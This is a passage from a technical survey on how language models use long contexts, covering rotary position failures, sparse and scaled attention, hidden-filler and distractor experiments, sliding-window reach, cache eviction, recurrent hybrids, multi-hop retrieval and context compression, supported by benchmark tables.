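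The strengths $r_n$ and offsets $\varphi_n$ come from the content of the query and key, $h$ is the number of pairs, and $B$ is a constant the developers choose. With 64 pairs and Llama 3's value of $B$, the fastest pair turns more than 5,200 times over a text of 32,768 tokens, and the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) analyses two ways attention with rotary position embeddings (RoPE) can fail in long contexts. In semantic reversal, the right key scores higher than a distractor at one distance but lower at another, although the content of both is unchanged. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the head to distinguish neighbouring positions.

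A made-up case shows why it is hard to keep the right key ahead of a distractor at every distance and still distinguish neighboring positions. Suppose the right key's score exceeds the distractor's by $2+3\cos m$ at a distance of $m$ tokens, where the slow pairs contribute the 2 and a fast pair contributes the $3\cos m$. This lead is 5 at distance zero but negative at about 27% of distances. Reducing the fast pair's strength from 3 to 1 keeps the lead positive everywhere, but it also reduces the most that a one-token shift can change the lead, from 2.9 to 0.96.

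The researchers prove that, under certain conditions and for a given comparison between two keys, at least one of the failures must occur once the text exceeds a certain length. The proof covers one head in one layer. In a whole model, some heads can match content while others track order, so the theorem sets no maximum length for the model.

Wu, Du and Peng also strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining. Accuracy improved in just under two thirds of 49 test settings, by as much as 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. Users should expect less improvement, because the researchers chose the best of several strengths for each setting using the same examples on which they reported accuracy.

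### Sharper attention functions

Since the necessary margin grows with $\log N$, one remedy is scalable softmax (SSMax), which multiplies a head's scores by a factor that also grows with $\log N$. A margin of 10 at a thousand tokens then becomes 15 at 32,000 and 20 at a million, and the relevant token's share of attention rises to 99% and 99.8% instead of falling. The method only helps if the relevant token already scores highest, because it also widens the lead of any distractor that outscores it.

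Another remedy replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. One family of such functions, called entmax, computes the weight of token $j$ from its score $s_j$ as

$$a_j=\big[(\alpha-1)\,s_j-\tau\big]_+^{\,1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero, and the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax. With $\alpha=2$ and scores of 2, 1.8 and 0.5, the threshold is 1.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Adding a million more tokens with scores below 1.4 would not change these weights.

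*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASEntmax, which combines entmax with a scaling factor that depends on text length and that each head learns separately. In one test, small models trained on 64-token sequences had to look up values by their keys in much longer sequences. In another, 420-million-parameter language models trained on 2,048-token texts had to find a planted item. The table gives accuracy in percent.

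| Attention function | Key lookup, 16,384 tokens | Key lookup, 65,536 tokens | Planted item, 16,000 tokens | Harder planted item, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SSMax | 90.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 | 14.8 |
| Entmax, without scaling | 66.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 25.4 |

Plain entmax did worse than softmax on the lookup task at 16,384 tokens, so exact zeros were not enough on their own. Scaling helped more, and entmax with scaling was the most accurate in all four tests. However, SSMax was better than this combination at copying very long sequences, and no function let a model sort a sequence eight times as long as those in training.

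All these tests measure how well models perform on texts far longer than their training texts. Developers usually train long-context models on long texts too, so the collapse in the softmax models' performance in the table does not predict where a commercial model will fail. The models in the table also lacked the rotary encoding that most current models use, so it is unclear how much ASEntmax would help those models.

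### Training against a model without retrieval heads

Knowing which heads retrieve also suggests a way to train them. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, present a method called RetMask:

1. Find the retrieval heads with the needle test.
2. Collect ordinary user requests, and let the model answer each one twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads switched off.
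3. Train the model to prefer the normal answer to the impaired one.

On HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, this raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7. The largest relative gains were in writing answers with citations, from 3.1 to 5.3, and in ranking passages by relevance, from 13.7 to 18.2. Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points at the same length.

Some of the improvement has little to do with retrieval heads. Llama gained 0.8 points when the researchers switched off other heads instead, and Qwen did slightly better with randomly chosen heads than with retrieval heads. The method also did not slow the decline with length. Llama's score fell by 9.6 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens before the training, and by 9.5 points after it. RetMask made the model somewhat better at using text of any length, which is plausible because the requests in the training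 data averaged only 64 tokens.

A model's ability to use long text can also vary widely between tasks. At 128,000 tokens, the untrained Llama model scored 95 on recalling planted facts but 3 on citing its sources.

### Hiding the added tokens

Extra tokens can lower a model's accuracy even when they are hidden from attention, which suggests that they do harm in some way besides taking attention away from the relevant tokens. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) hid the extra tokens and still found large losses. They divided each problem into a question and the evidence needed to answer it, and put filler between the two. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without filler.

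The researchers then hid the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but they still counted the filler in the position numbers. This table shows accuracy before and after they inserted 30,000 hidden tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
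| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Even the smallest loss was 7.9 points. Nothing in these runs could distract the model or dilute its attention, so Du and colleagues conclude that length itself reduces performance.

The paper's case for perfect retrieval is weaker than it seems, because the models recited the evidence in separate runs, one token at a time. To add three numbers, a model has to bring all three together at one position, in layers that can still use them. A model could recite the numbers correctly and still fail to do this. A remedy tested in the same paper is consistent with this reading. When Mistral first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from its recitation alone, its accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

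In another experiment, the researchers put blank space before both the evidence and the question, so that the two were adjacent. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, so the distance between evidence and question can't be the only cause. But the models could attend to the blank space, so the drop could have come from the length of the input or from diluted attention. The researchers could test larger commercial models only with visible blank space, and the results were mixed. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

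### Neutral text and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length itself makes models less reliable, at least when a model only has to find a fact. Liu gave five open models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), hidden from attention, or made up of statements in the same form about 51 other nouns. Liu kept the length of the text and the position of the relevant statement the same.

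For each run, Liu measured how far the probability of the right code fell compared with a prompt that contained no filler. This is the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, where the first two rows use random numbers as filler:

| Surrounding text | Median loss | Probability of the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral and visible | 0.004 nats | almost unchanged |
| Neutral and hidden | 1.20 nats | divided by about 3 |
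| Competing statements | 4.76 nats | divided by about 117 |

Accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with neutral text and fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing statements at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models also stayed accurate with neutral text, though Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, already lost some accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

The middle row is a serious problem for the argument from hidden filler. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 46 points lower when the filler was hidden than when it was visible. Distance cannot explain this drop, because the evidence is equally far away in both cases. Liu attributes it to the long gaps that hiding tokens creates in the position numbers, which never occur in training. Alternatively, visible filler tokens may relay information, and hiding them removes those routes. In either case, the drop in accuracy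 from hiding tokens does not isolate the effect of length.

Liu's argument that competing statements cause the loss also has a weakness, because those statements make the question ambiguous. Nearly all the loss came from rivals, meaning statements that gave the same noun a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.02–0.34 nats without a rival and 1.38–3.24 nats with at least one. But if a text gives two codes for the river, nothing in the question shows which is correct, and a reader who divided the probability evenly between them would lose 0.69 nats. The texts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rivals on average, so an even split would lose about 3.9 nats. Much of the 4.76 nats that Liu measured in those texts therefore reflects the ambiguity of the question.

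Competing statements about other nouns leave the answer clear, and they did little harm. Liu could measure their effect only in short texts, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a competing statement.

The study's other main result is that attention to the evidence explained more of the variance in the loss than the length of the text did. In each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, and across 126,473 trials recorded the average share of their attention that went to the evidence. For texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this share explained 35–58% of the variance, and the logarithm of the length explained 2–8%. For two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the figures were 32–33% and 2–3%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely declined until the share fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short prompt, and then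 worsened rapidly.

These are correlations, since Liu did not intervene on the attention. Competing statements in a text would reduce both the attention share and the accuracy even if neither caused the other. In texts without competing statements, the share explained only 2–10% of the variance. To test for causation, researchers could keep the competing statements and restore the heads' attention share to its value in the short prompt. If the model then answered correctly, that would show the lost attention had caused the errors.

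The question is still open for reasoning. Liu repeated the hidden-filler test on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with two models and also found losses of 11 to 18 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text, 53.9% when it was hidden text and 36.0% when it was blank space. Neutral text lowered accuracy only slightly here too, but this comparison stops at 4,096 tokens, well below the 30,000 at which Du and colleagues saw their largest losses. Blank space lowered accuracy the most, so it is a poor substitute for neutral text.

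### When the question and the answer share few words

The questions in Liu's prompts repeat the evidence almost word for word, which should give the relevant tokens a large margin, but many real questions don't match the evidence this closely. NoLiMa, a test from early 2025, removed the shared words. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to connect the museum to Helsinki to identify the sentence as relevant. Models did much worse on this test as the text grew.

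Chroma, which develops retrieval technology for AI applications, separated some of these effects in *Context Rot* (2025). Its researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight text lengths and with the needle in eleven positions. They wrote eight needles for each question, some worded much like the question and others less so. The models could answer from any of the needles in short texts, but their accuracy fell faster with length when the needle was less similar to the question. The needle's position made no notable difference in this simple task, whereas Nelson Liu and colleagues had reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle.

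The softmax formula probably explains why wording matters, although Chroma did not examine attention. If a match by meaning has a margin of 5 instead of 10, its share of attention among a thousand tokens is 13% instead of 96%. Neutral text that barely affects retrieval with an exact match could then impair it substantially.

Chroma also tested distractors that leave the right answer clear. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor might contain advice from a college professor or the worst advice from a classmate. Adding one distractor reduced accuracy, adding four reduced it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. This is better evidence than Liu's distractors that competing text makes models fail, because a careful reader could answer every question correctly. When unsure, Claude models tended to say that they could not find an answer,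 while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in order, a result that doesn't fit either side of the dispute. Both versions contain the same sentences, so neither the number of sentences nor their similarity to the needle explains the difference, and Chroma has no explanation for it.

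In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model was more accurate with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had the whole history but said the dates of two events were missing, although the history included them. Letting the models reason first improved their answers with both versions, but they were still less accurate with the whole history.

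### Telling similar items apart and following links

The newest models do so well at finding a single needle that developers now report harder tests. The tests differ in what a model has to do with distant text:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | Find one sentence that shares words with the question |
| NoLiMa | Find one sentence that matches only by meaning |
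| MRCR | Return, for example, the fifth of several similar answers in a long conversation |
| GraphWalks, "parents" | List the items in a network that link directly to a given item |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Start at one item and explore the network step by step |

MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. In the eight-needle version, several candidates match the topic of a request, and only their order identifies the right one. A longer text makes MRCR harder mainly by adding material to search, whereas in GraphWalks the network grows with the text. Chroma notes that a falling GraphWalks score may therefore reflect a harder problem as well as a longer input. Searching a network should also require high bandwidth between positions.

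The next table gives MRCR scores for eight needles. The GPT figures are from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Gemini figures are from a copy of Google's results on timkellogg.me (2025) that does not label the context lengths. The lengths are probably 128,000 and a million tokens, because Google reported MRCR for Gemini 2.5 Pro at those two lengths.

| Model | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
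|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |

The Gemini result dates from November 2025, so it can't be used to judge Google's current models. Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, up from about 18.5% for an earlier version. GPT-6 Astra's score shows that a transformer-based product can tell similar items apart almost perfectly across most of a million tokens. Competition between similar passages therefore doesn't necessarily prevent attention from finding the right one at such lengths.

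Anthropic's results are for GraphWalks, scored with F1, a measure out of 100 that counts both missing and wrong items. Agentpedia quotes them from the company's system card of June 2026:

| Model | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the "parents" task at a million tokens. It could find direct links almost without error at that length, so most of the 18-point gap between this score and its breadth-first search score probably comes from having to combine many links, where each search depends on the one before.

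Progress on this task has been fast. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, lists breadth-first search scores of 21.4% for GPT-5.4, 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Mythos Preview on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens.

These scores don't measure what attention can do in a single pass. OpenAI reports each model's best result across levels of reasoning effort, and a model that reasons can search the text again with every token it writes. Developers would have to publish scores without reasoning as well to show how much of the gain comes from better attention.

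## Models that limit or compress what can be read from the past

A model with full attention keeps the keys and values of every earlier position, so any later token can attend to "Tuesday". The memory and computation this takes grow with the length of the text. Many newer models reduce both by restricting what later positions can read. Some layers read only a window of recent tokens, some compress the past into a memory of fixed size, and some select a few past tokens. The software that runs a model can also delete or compress entries in its KV cache. When a design discards old states, it permanently loses any content that the remaining states haven't already picked up.

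### How far stacked windows reach

In a sliding-window layer with a window of $W$ tokens, position $t$ reads positions $t-W+1$ to $t$. One layer can therefore move content forward by at most $W-1$ positions. The states it reads may already contain content from further back, so every layer extends the reach by the same amount. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write the reach $R$ after each layer as

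$$R_0=0,\qquad R_{\ell}=R_{\ell-1}+(W-1),\qquad R_L=L(W-1)$$

A model with 32 layers and a window of 1,000 tokens has a nominal reach of 31,968 tokens. If every layer has a window, information from tokens further back cannot reach the prediction.

Guangxuan Xiao argued in 2025 that the usable reach is much shorter. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises the claim as a reach of about one window's length, regardless of depth, and the blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) explains the argument. Xiao assumes that attention spreads evenly over the window. Without a residual stream, content then moves a random distance between 0 and $W-1$ in each layer, and the total distance has a standard deviation of about $0.29W\sqrt L$, here 1,640 tokens. Xiao takes the range to grow with this standard deviation, and so only with the square root of the depth. But this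 is the spread around an average distance of $L(W-1)/2$, nearly 16,000 tokens, which grows in proportion to depth.

The residual stream shortens the reach much more. Suppose a state keeps a share $r$ of its own content in each layer and takes only $1-r$ from the window. Content from a distance $d$ needs at least $d/W$ moves, and each one multiplies its strength by $1-r$, so Xiao bounds its influence by a constant times

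$$(1-r)^{d/W}$$

With $r=0.9$, this factor falls to 1% after two windows. The number of layers doesn't appear in it, and Xiao concludes that adding layers doesn't help.

That conclusion is too strong, because the factor describes only one route. In a 32-layer model, two moves can occur in any of 496 pairs of layers. The right-hand column gives the total over all routes under the same assumptions.

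| Distance back | Xiao's factor | Share of the final state from further back, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 window | 10% | 69% |
| 2 windows | 1% | 31% |
| 3 windows | 0.1% | 9% |
| 4 windows | 0.01% | 2% |
| 5 windows | 0.001% | 0.3% |

Under these assumptions, the usable reach is about four windows, longer than Xiao's two but far short of the nominal 32. It also grows with depth, since the average distance is $L(1-r)W/2$. A trained head could exceed this estimate by putting most of its weight on one relevant position instead of spreading it evenly.

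### After the source has left the cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether trained models pass content on in this way. They gave five models a cache of 512 positions and dropped the oldest position whenever a new one arrived, without recomputing the rest. Each text contained a secret code, then filler, then a request for the code. They compared the scores of four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the first column below, the code had only just left the cache. In the second, a longer phrase introduced the code, which was eight tokens further outside the cache.

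| Model | Just out of reach | Longer phrase, further out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

Models that processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch did little better than chance. The retained states must therefore have stored information about the code while it was still readable, which makes them relay positions. In the hardest test, at least 512 filler tokens separated the code from an earlier statement of which marker would precede it. By the time of the question, the code had been outside the final window for 32 to 256 tokens. Muse Glimmer still averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance.

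Mistral and Muse Glimmer both have sliding windows in their published designs, so training with windows may teach models to pass content on. But the five models also differ in size and training data, and separating these causes would require comparing otherwise identical models. The distances were also short, with the code never more than about one and a half windows from the end, and choosing among four answers takes only two bits.

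### What a cache can afford to delete

Dropping the oldest positions removes the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink. If a head gives 90% of its weight to that token, deleting it multiplies all the other weights by ten. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the resulting loss of performance as catastrophic. StreamingLLM (2023) avoids it by permanently keeping the first few tokens and the recent window. This keeps text generation stable but does not preserve facts from the middle of the text. DeLise and Cromelin dropped the first tokens and still got good answers, but their model only had to rank four candidates, which is a more lenient test than writing fluent text.

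OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead learn an extra number $b$ for each head, which takes part in the softmax but has no value vector:

$$a_{t,j}=\frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{e^{b}+\sum_i e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

Here $s_{t,j}$ is the attention score. The weights can now sum to less than one, so when a head has nothing relevant to read, the model doesn't need a stored token to absorb the leftover attention.

H2O, also from 2023, keeps in its cache the tokens that have received the most attention so far. This works if past attention predicts future use. A room number that appears once and matters only to the last question may receive little attention before that question arrives, so H2O may already have dropped it.

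### A memory of fixed size

Recurrent layers, including state-space models such as Mamba, keep one running state instead of separate keys and values for each token. In Kimi Delta Attention, a widely used recent design, each head's state is a matrix $S_t$. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the layer looks up the value that the state currently returns for the new key, compares it with the new value and writes only the difference. It also lets old content decay. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) gives the update, here with vectors as columns:

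$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(g_t)\,(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_t v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

The numbers in $g_t$ set how much of the old state remains, $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes, and $o_t$ is the layer's readout for the query $q_t$.

If two keys are perpendicular, storing the second key-value pair leaves the first value intact. But keys of 128 numbers allow only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so once a head stores more than 128 pairs, the values it reads out start to contain parts of one another. A layer with 16 heads of this size holds 262,144 numbers, however long the text. Full attention with 16 heads of the same size would store that many after 64 tokens.

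Decay also limits the memory. *Stuck on "A"* describes a small language model in which researchers replaced 21 of 28 attention layers with such recurrent layers. At the start of training, the stored content had a median half-life of about 6.3 tokens, which would leave 0.1% after 63 tokens. Training can lengthen the half-life, and some entries last much longer than others because the gates depend on the text.

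A recurrent layer's state is an architectural bottleneck in the strict sense, because any information about earlier text that reaches a later position through that layer must pass through the state. What the state keeps is determined before the later text is processed, whereas full attention can select from all earlier positions based on what the later position needs.

### Factual routes in Mamba and GPT-2

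Despite this difference, Mamba and GPT-2 recall facts by partly similar routes. Endy and colleagues could apply attention knockout to Mamba because its output at position $t$ is a sum of contributions from earlier positions. In a simplified form, the weight of position $j$ is

$$M_{t,j}=C_t\Big(\prod_{i=j+1}^{t}A_i\Big)B_j$$

$B_j$ determines what position $j$ adds to the state, the $A_i$ determine how much of it remains after each update, and $C_t$ determines what position $t$ reads from the state. Setting $M_{t,j}$ to zero removes position $j$'s contribution to position $t$ in that layer.

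Transformers and Mamba models both depend on a late read from the subject. GPT-2 also depended on the first token, as did nearly all the Llama and Mistral models tested, but the Mamba models did not. This supports the explanation that attention sinks arise because attention weights have to sum to one, since Mamba's weights don't.

Mamba's channels lose information at different rates, so the researchers could also block them separately. They sorted the channels by decay rate and cut the connection from the subject to the last position in only a third of them at a time. Cutting it in the slowest-decaying third had almost the same effect as cutting it in all the channels, while cutting it in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. Factual content therefore seems to travel mainly in the channels that retain information longest.

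The subjects were only a few words from the end of the prompt, and the facts came from the models' weights. The experiment therefore shows a shared route over a short distance, but it doesn't show that Mamba's state can hold a fact from the prompt for thousands of tokens.

### Which models mix layer types, and in what ratio

Many developers now combine a few full-attention layers with layers that need less compute. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron-3-Ultra as open-weight examples with recurrent layers. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the layer counts for Kimi K3, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives them for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H. Muse Glimmer and the 209-billion-parameter *InfiX-V1* (2026) use windowed attention instead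 of recurrent layers.

| Model | Cheap layers | Cheap to full |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 recurrent, with 24 full | about 3:1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 recurrent, with 15 full | 3:1 |
| AliceAI 80B | recurrent | 3:1 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 24 recurrent, with 4 full | 6:1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | windows of 2,048 tokens | 3:1 |
| InfiX-V1 | windows | 3:1 |

The preference for 3:1 has some experimental support. For Kimi Linear, an earlier model in the Kimi family, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a perplexity of 5.77 with full attention only, 5.66 at a ratio of 1:1, 5.65 at 3:1 and 5.70 at 7:1. The differences are small. The 1:1 model predicts text about as well as the 3:1 model, but twice the share of its layers have a growing cache.

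Average prediction error is a poor measure of how well a model handles long-range dependencies, because most words depend on nearby text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) measured language ability and recall separately. In most designs, language scores stayed between about 0.55 and 0.57 at every ratio of linear to full attention layers. Recall scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.35 without full attention and rose as the share of full attention grew. At a ratio of 3:1, most designs came close to or exceeded the 0.42 scored by a model with full attention throughout.

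The InfiX team compared full attention with a 3:1 mix in a 16-billion-parameter model with windows of 512 tokens. The mix averaged 29.1 on seven benchmarks, against 30.3 for full attention. In a second comparison on eleven benchmarks, longer query and key vectors and more key-value heads in the window layers raised the mix's average to 36.5, against 35.6 for full attention. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or programming, so the result doesn't show that larger window layers can replace long-range reading.

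*What Broke & Why* also cites a test in which removing the recurrent layers from a hybrid multiplied its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. However, a 3:1 model has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, so these figures don't compare the effect of removing the same number of each.

### When recurrent layers learn to retrieve first

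Hybrid models include full-attention layers to find distant content, but training doesn't guarantee that those layers learn to find it. Shen and colleagues trained small models with two recurrent and two attention layers to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. To see which layers the copying depended on, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output from a run with a different digit, then measured how far the correct digit's lead fell.

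The recurrent layers came to do most of the retrieval. When the researchers froze those layers' weights partway through training, the attention layers quickly learned to retrieve, and their gradients grew to about ten times the usual size. This happened because once one layer makes the prediction correct, little error is left to train another. If the freeze started early and lasted long enough, the attention layers still did more of the retrieval than the recurrent layers after it ended. The attention layers also did more of the retrieval when a larger share of the examples had long gaps.

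This task suits a recurrent state unusually well because five digits contain fewer than 17 bits and the blank spaces add nothing to remember. But freezing the recurrent layers early also improved retrieval and prediction in language models of up to a billion parameters. Searching for retrieval heads in a hybrid model's attention layers could therefore miss part of the model's retrieval.

### Selecting a few past tokens

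Sparse attention reads a small number of past positions, which can be fixed in advance. If each layer reads the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions back, content can cross 1,000 tokens in six steps (512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8). According to *LT2* (2026), the reach of such a pattern grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the reach of a window grows linearly. However, the five intermediate positions must store the content before the model reads the question.

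A model can also attend only to the tokens with the highest attention scores. If the cache stays complete, a token skipped for one query is still available for later ones. In some recent hybrid models, one full-attention layer scores all earlier tokens, and the layers above it, which use less compute, read only the few with the highest scores.

Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, proved a limit for this arrangement. Their task is a double lookup, $f_1(f_2(x))$, in tables of $n$ entries with $x$ at the end of the prompt. The block has any number of recurrent layers, then one full-attention layer, then $L_{\text{post}}$ layers that may each read the $\kappa$ best tokens. With width $d$ and numbers of $p$ bits, it can solve every case only if

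$$p\,d\,(L_{\text{post}}+\kappa+1)=\Omega(\sqrt n)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The selection depends on $x$, so it can find the entry for $f_2(x)$, but the entry needed next depends on the value of $f_2(x)$. The proof treats the block as a conversation among three people, each of whom lacks one of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $x$.

The bound applies only at sizes far larger than those used in practice. With a width of 4,096, 16-bit numbers, three upper layers and no access to the cache, the left side of the inequality is 262,144. If the constant were 1, the block would be certain to fail only at about 69 billion entries or more. Real hybrids also stack many blocks, and Kimi K3 has 24 full-attention layers.

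The remedy, MuRA, selects the best earlier tokens for the current position, then the best earlier tokens for each of those, and so on for $m$ hops. The upper layers read from all the selected tokens. In the prompt, the table for $f_1$ comes before the table for $f_2$, so the model can link each entry of $f_2$ to its continuation in $f_1$ before $x$ appears. With $m$ hops, a block of fixed width can follow $m$ lookups, but $m+1$ lookups require a size that grows at least as fast as $n^{1/(m+1)}$.

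Eitan and colleagues trained small blocks on tables of 25 to 30 entries. The MuRA versions all read about 32 tokens. Guessing would give about 4% accuracy.

| Upper layers | 1 lookup | 2 lookups | 3 lookups | 4 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRA, 1 hop | 83% | 44% | 6% | 4% |
| MuRA, 2 hops | 100% | 99% | 30% | 4% |
| MuRA, 3 hops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| MuRA, 4 hops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
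| Window of 32 tokens | 100% | 85% | 60% | 4% |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 82% | 26% | 14% | 8% |

The steps match the theory closely. The tables are far too small for the bound to apply, so the failures reflect what these blocks learned, not what they could compute in principle. Nobody has yet shown that the method helps a full language model on ordinary text.

### Sharing the text among compression tokens

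Context compression, which represents a long text with a few vectors, loses information through dilution across layers. Ye and colleagues found another source of loss, which they call a lack of allocation. Each compression token has its own softmax, so all of them can attend to the same passage. In ICAE, a standard method, the compression tokens' attention patterns were highly correlated, and many text tokens received little attention from any of them.

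Their replacement plans all the transfers together. Let $\Pi_{t,k}$ be the amount that text position $t$ sends to summary vector $k$, and $U_{t,k}$ a measure of how well the two match. The plan minimizes

$$\sum_{t,k}\Pi_{t,k}(1-U_{t,k}),\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_k\Pi_{t,k}=\rho_t,\quad \sum_t\Pi_{t,k}=\frac1K$$

Each position has a learned budget $\rho_t$ that limits the weight it can contribute, and each of the $K$ summary vectors receives the same total weight. If a striking name has a budget of 0.4 and there are two summary vectors, together they can take at most 0.4 from the name and must draw at least 0.6 from the rest of the text.

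Ye and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-1B on six question-answering datasets, with contexts of up to 512 tokens. The question was not part of the compressor's input. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | Compression | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | none | 66.7 |
| ICAE | 4 times | 56.2 |
| New method | 4 times | 66.6 |
| New method without the shared plan | 4 times | 61.9 |
| New method | 8 times | 58.7 |
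| New method | 16 times | 52.5 |

The shared plan accounts for 4.6 points. To check that the summaries were not just easier for Llama to read, the researchers trained a new decoder from scratch to reconstruct the original text, using the larger Llama-3.2-3B as the base model. The decoder scored 0.946 with the new summaries and 0.635 with ICAE's, on a scale where 1 means full recovery and 0 means uniform guessing. This is good evidence that the new summaries preserve more of the text.

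With contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, the compressed version scored 44.0 and the full text 37.3. Compression can't add information about the text, so the gain must come from how the systems were trained or from the summary being easier to use than the full text.

### Which conclusions carry over

The timing constraint also applies to all these designs, because each layer still receives its input from the layer below. Recurrent layers relax the limit on successive steps, because they can transform their state once per token.

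The guarantee that different prompts produce different final states does not hold for a model made only of window layers. If two prompts differ only in a token more than $L(W-1)$ positions back, their final states are identical, even in exact arithmetic. Early tokens also lose their advantage in path counts, because a token that far back has no path to the prediction.

Failures to use distant text also have to be diagnosed differently in these models. When a fact is missing from the last position, a later layer of a full-attention model may still fetch it, but a purely recurrent or window-based model can use only what has survived in its remaining states. The small transformers in the coin experiment probably reread the source to recover an outcome that no later position had kept, so we can't assume the same result for a model without access to the source.

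Limiting attention to a window keeps distant tokens from competing for a head's attention, but it also prevents the head from reading them. In a 2,048-token window, a relevant token that scores 10 above each of the others gets 91% of the head's attention, however long the text becomes. In a hybrid model, the full-attention layers still attend to the whole text, so the results on competition and attention share still apply to those layers.
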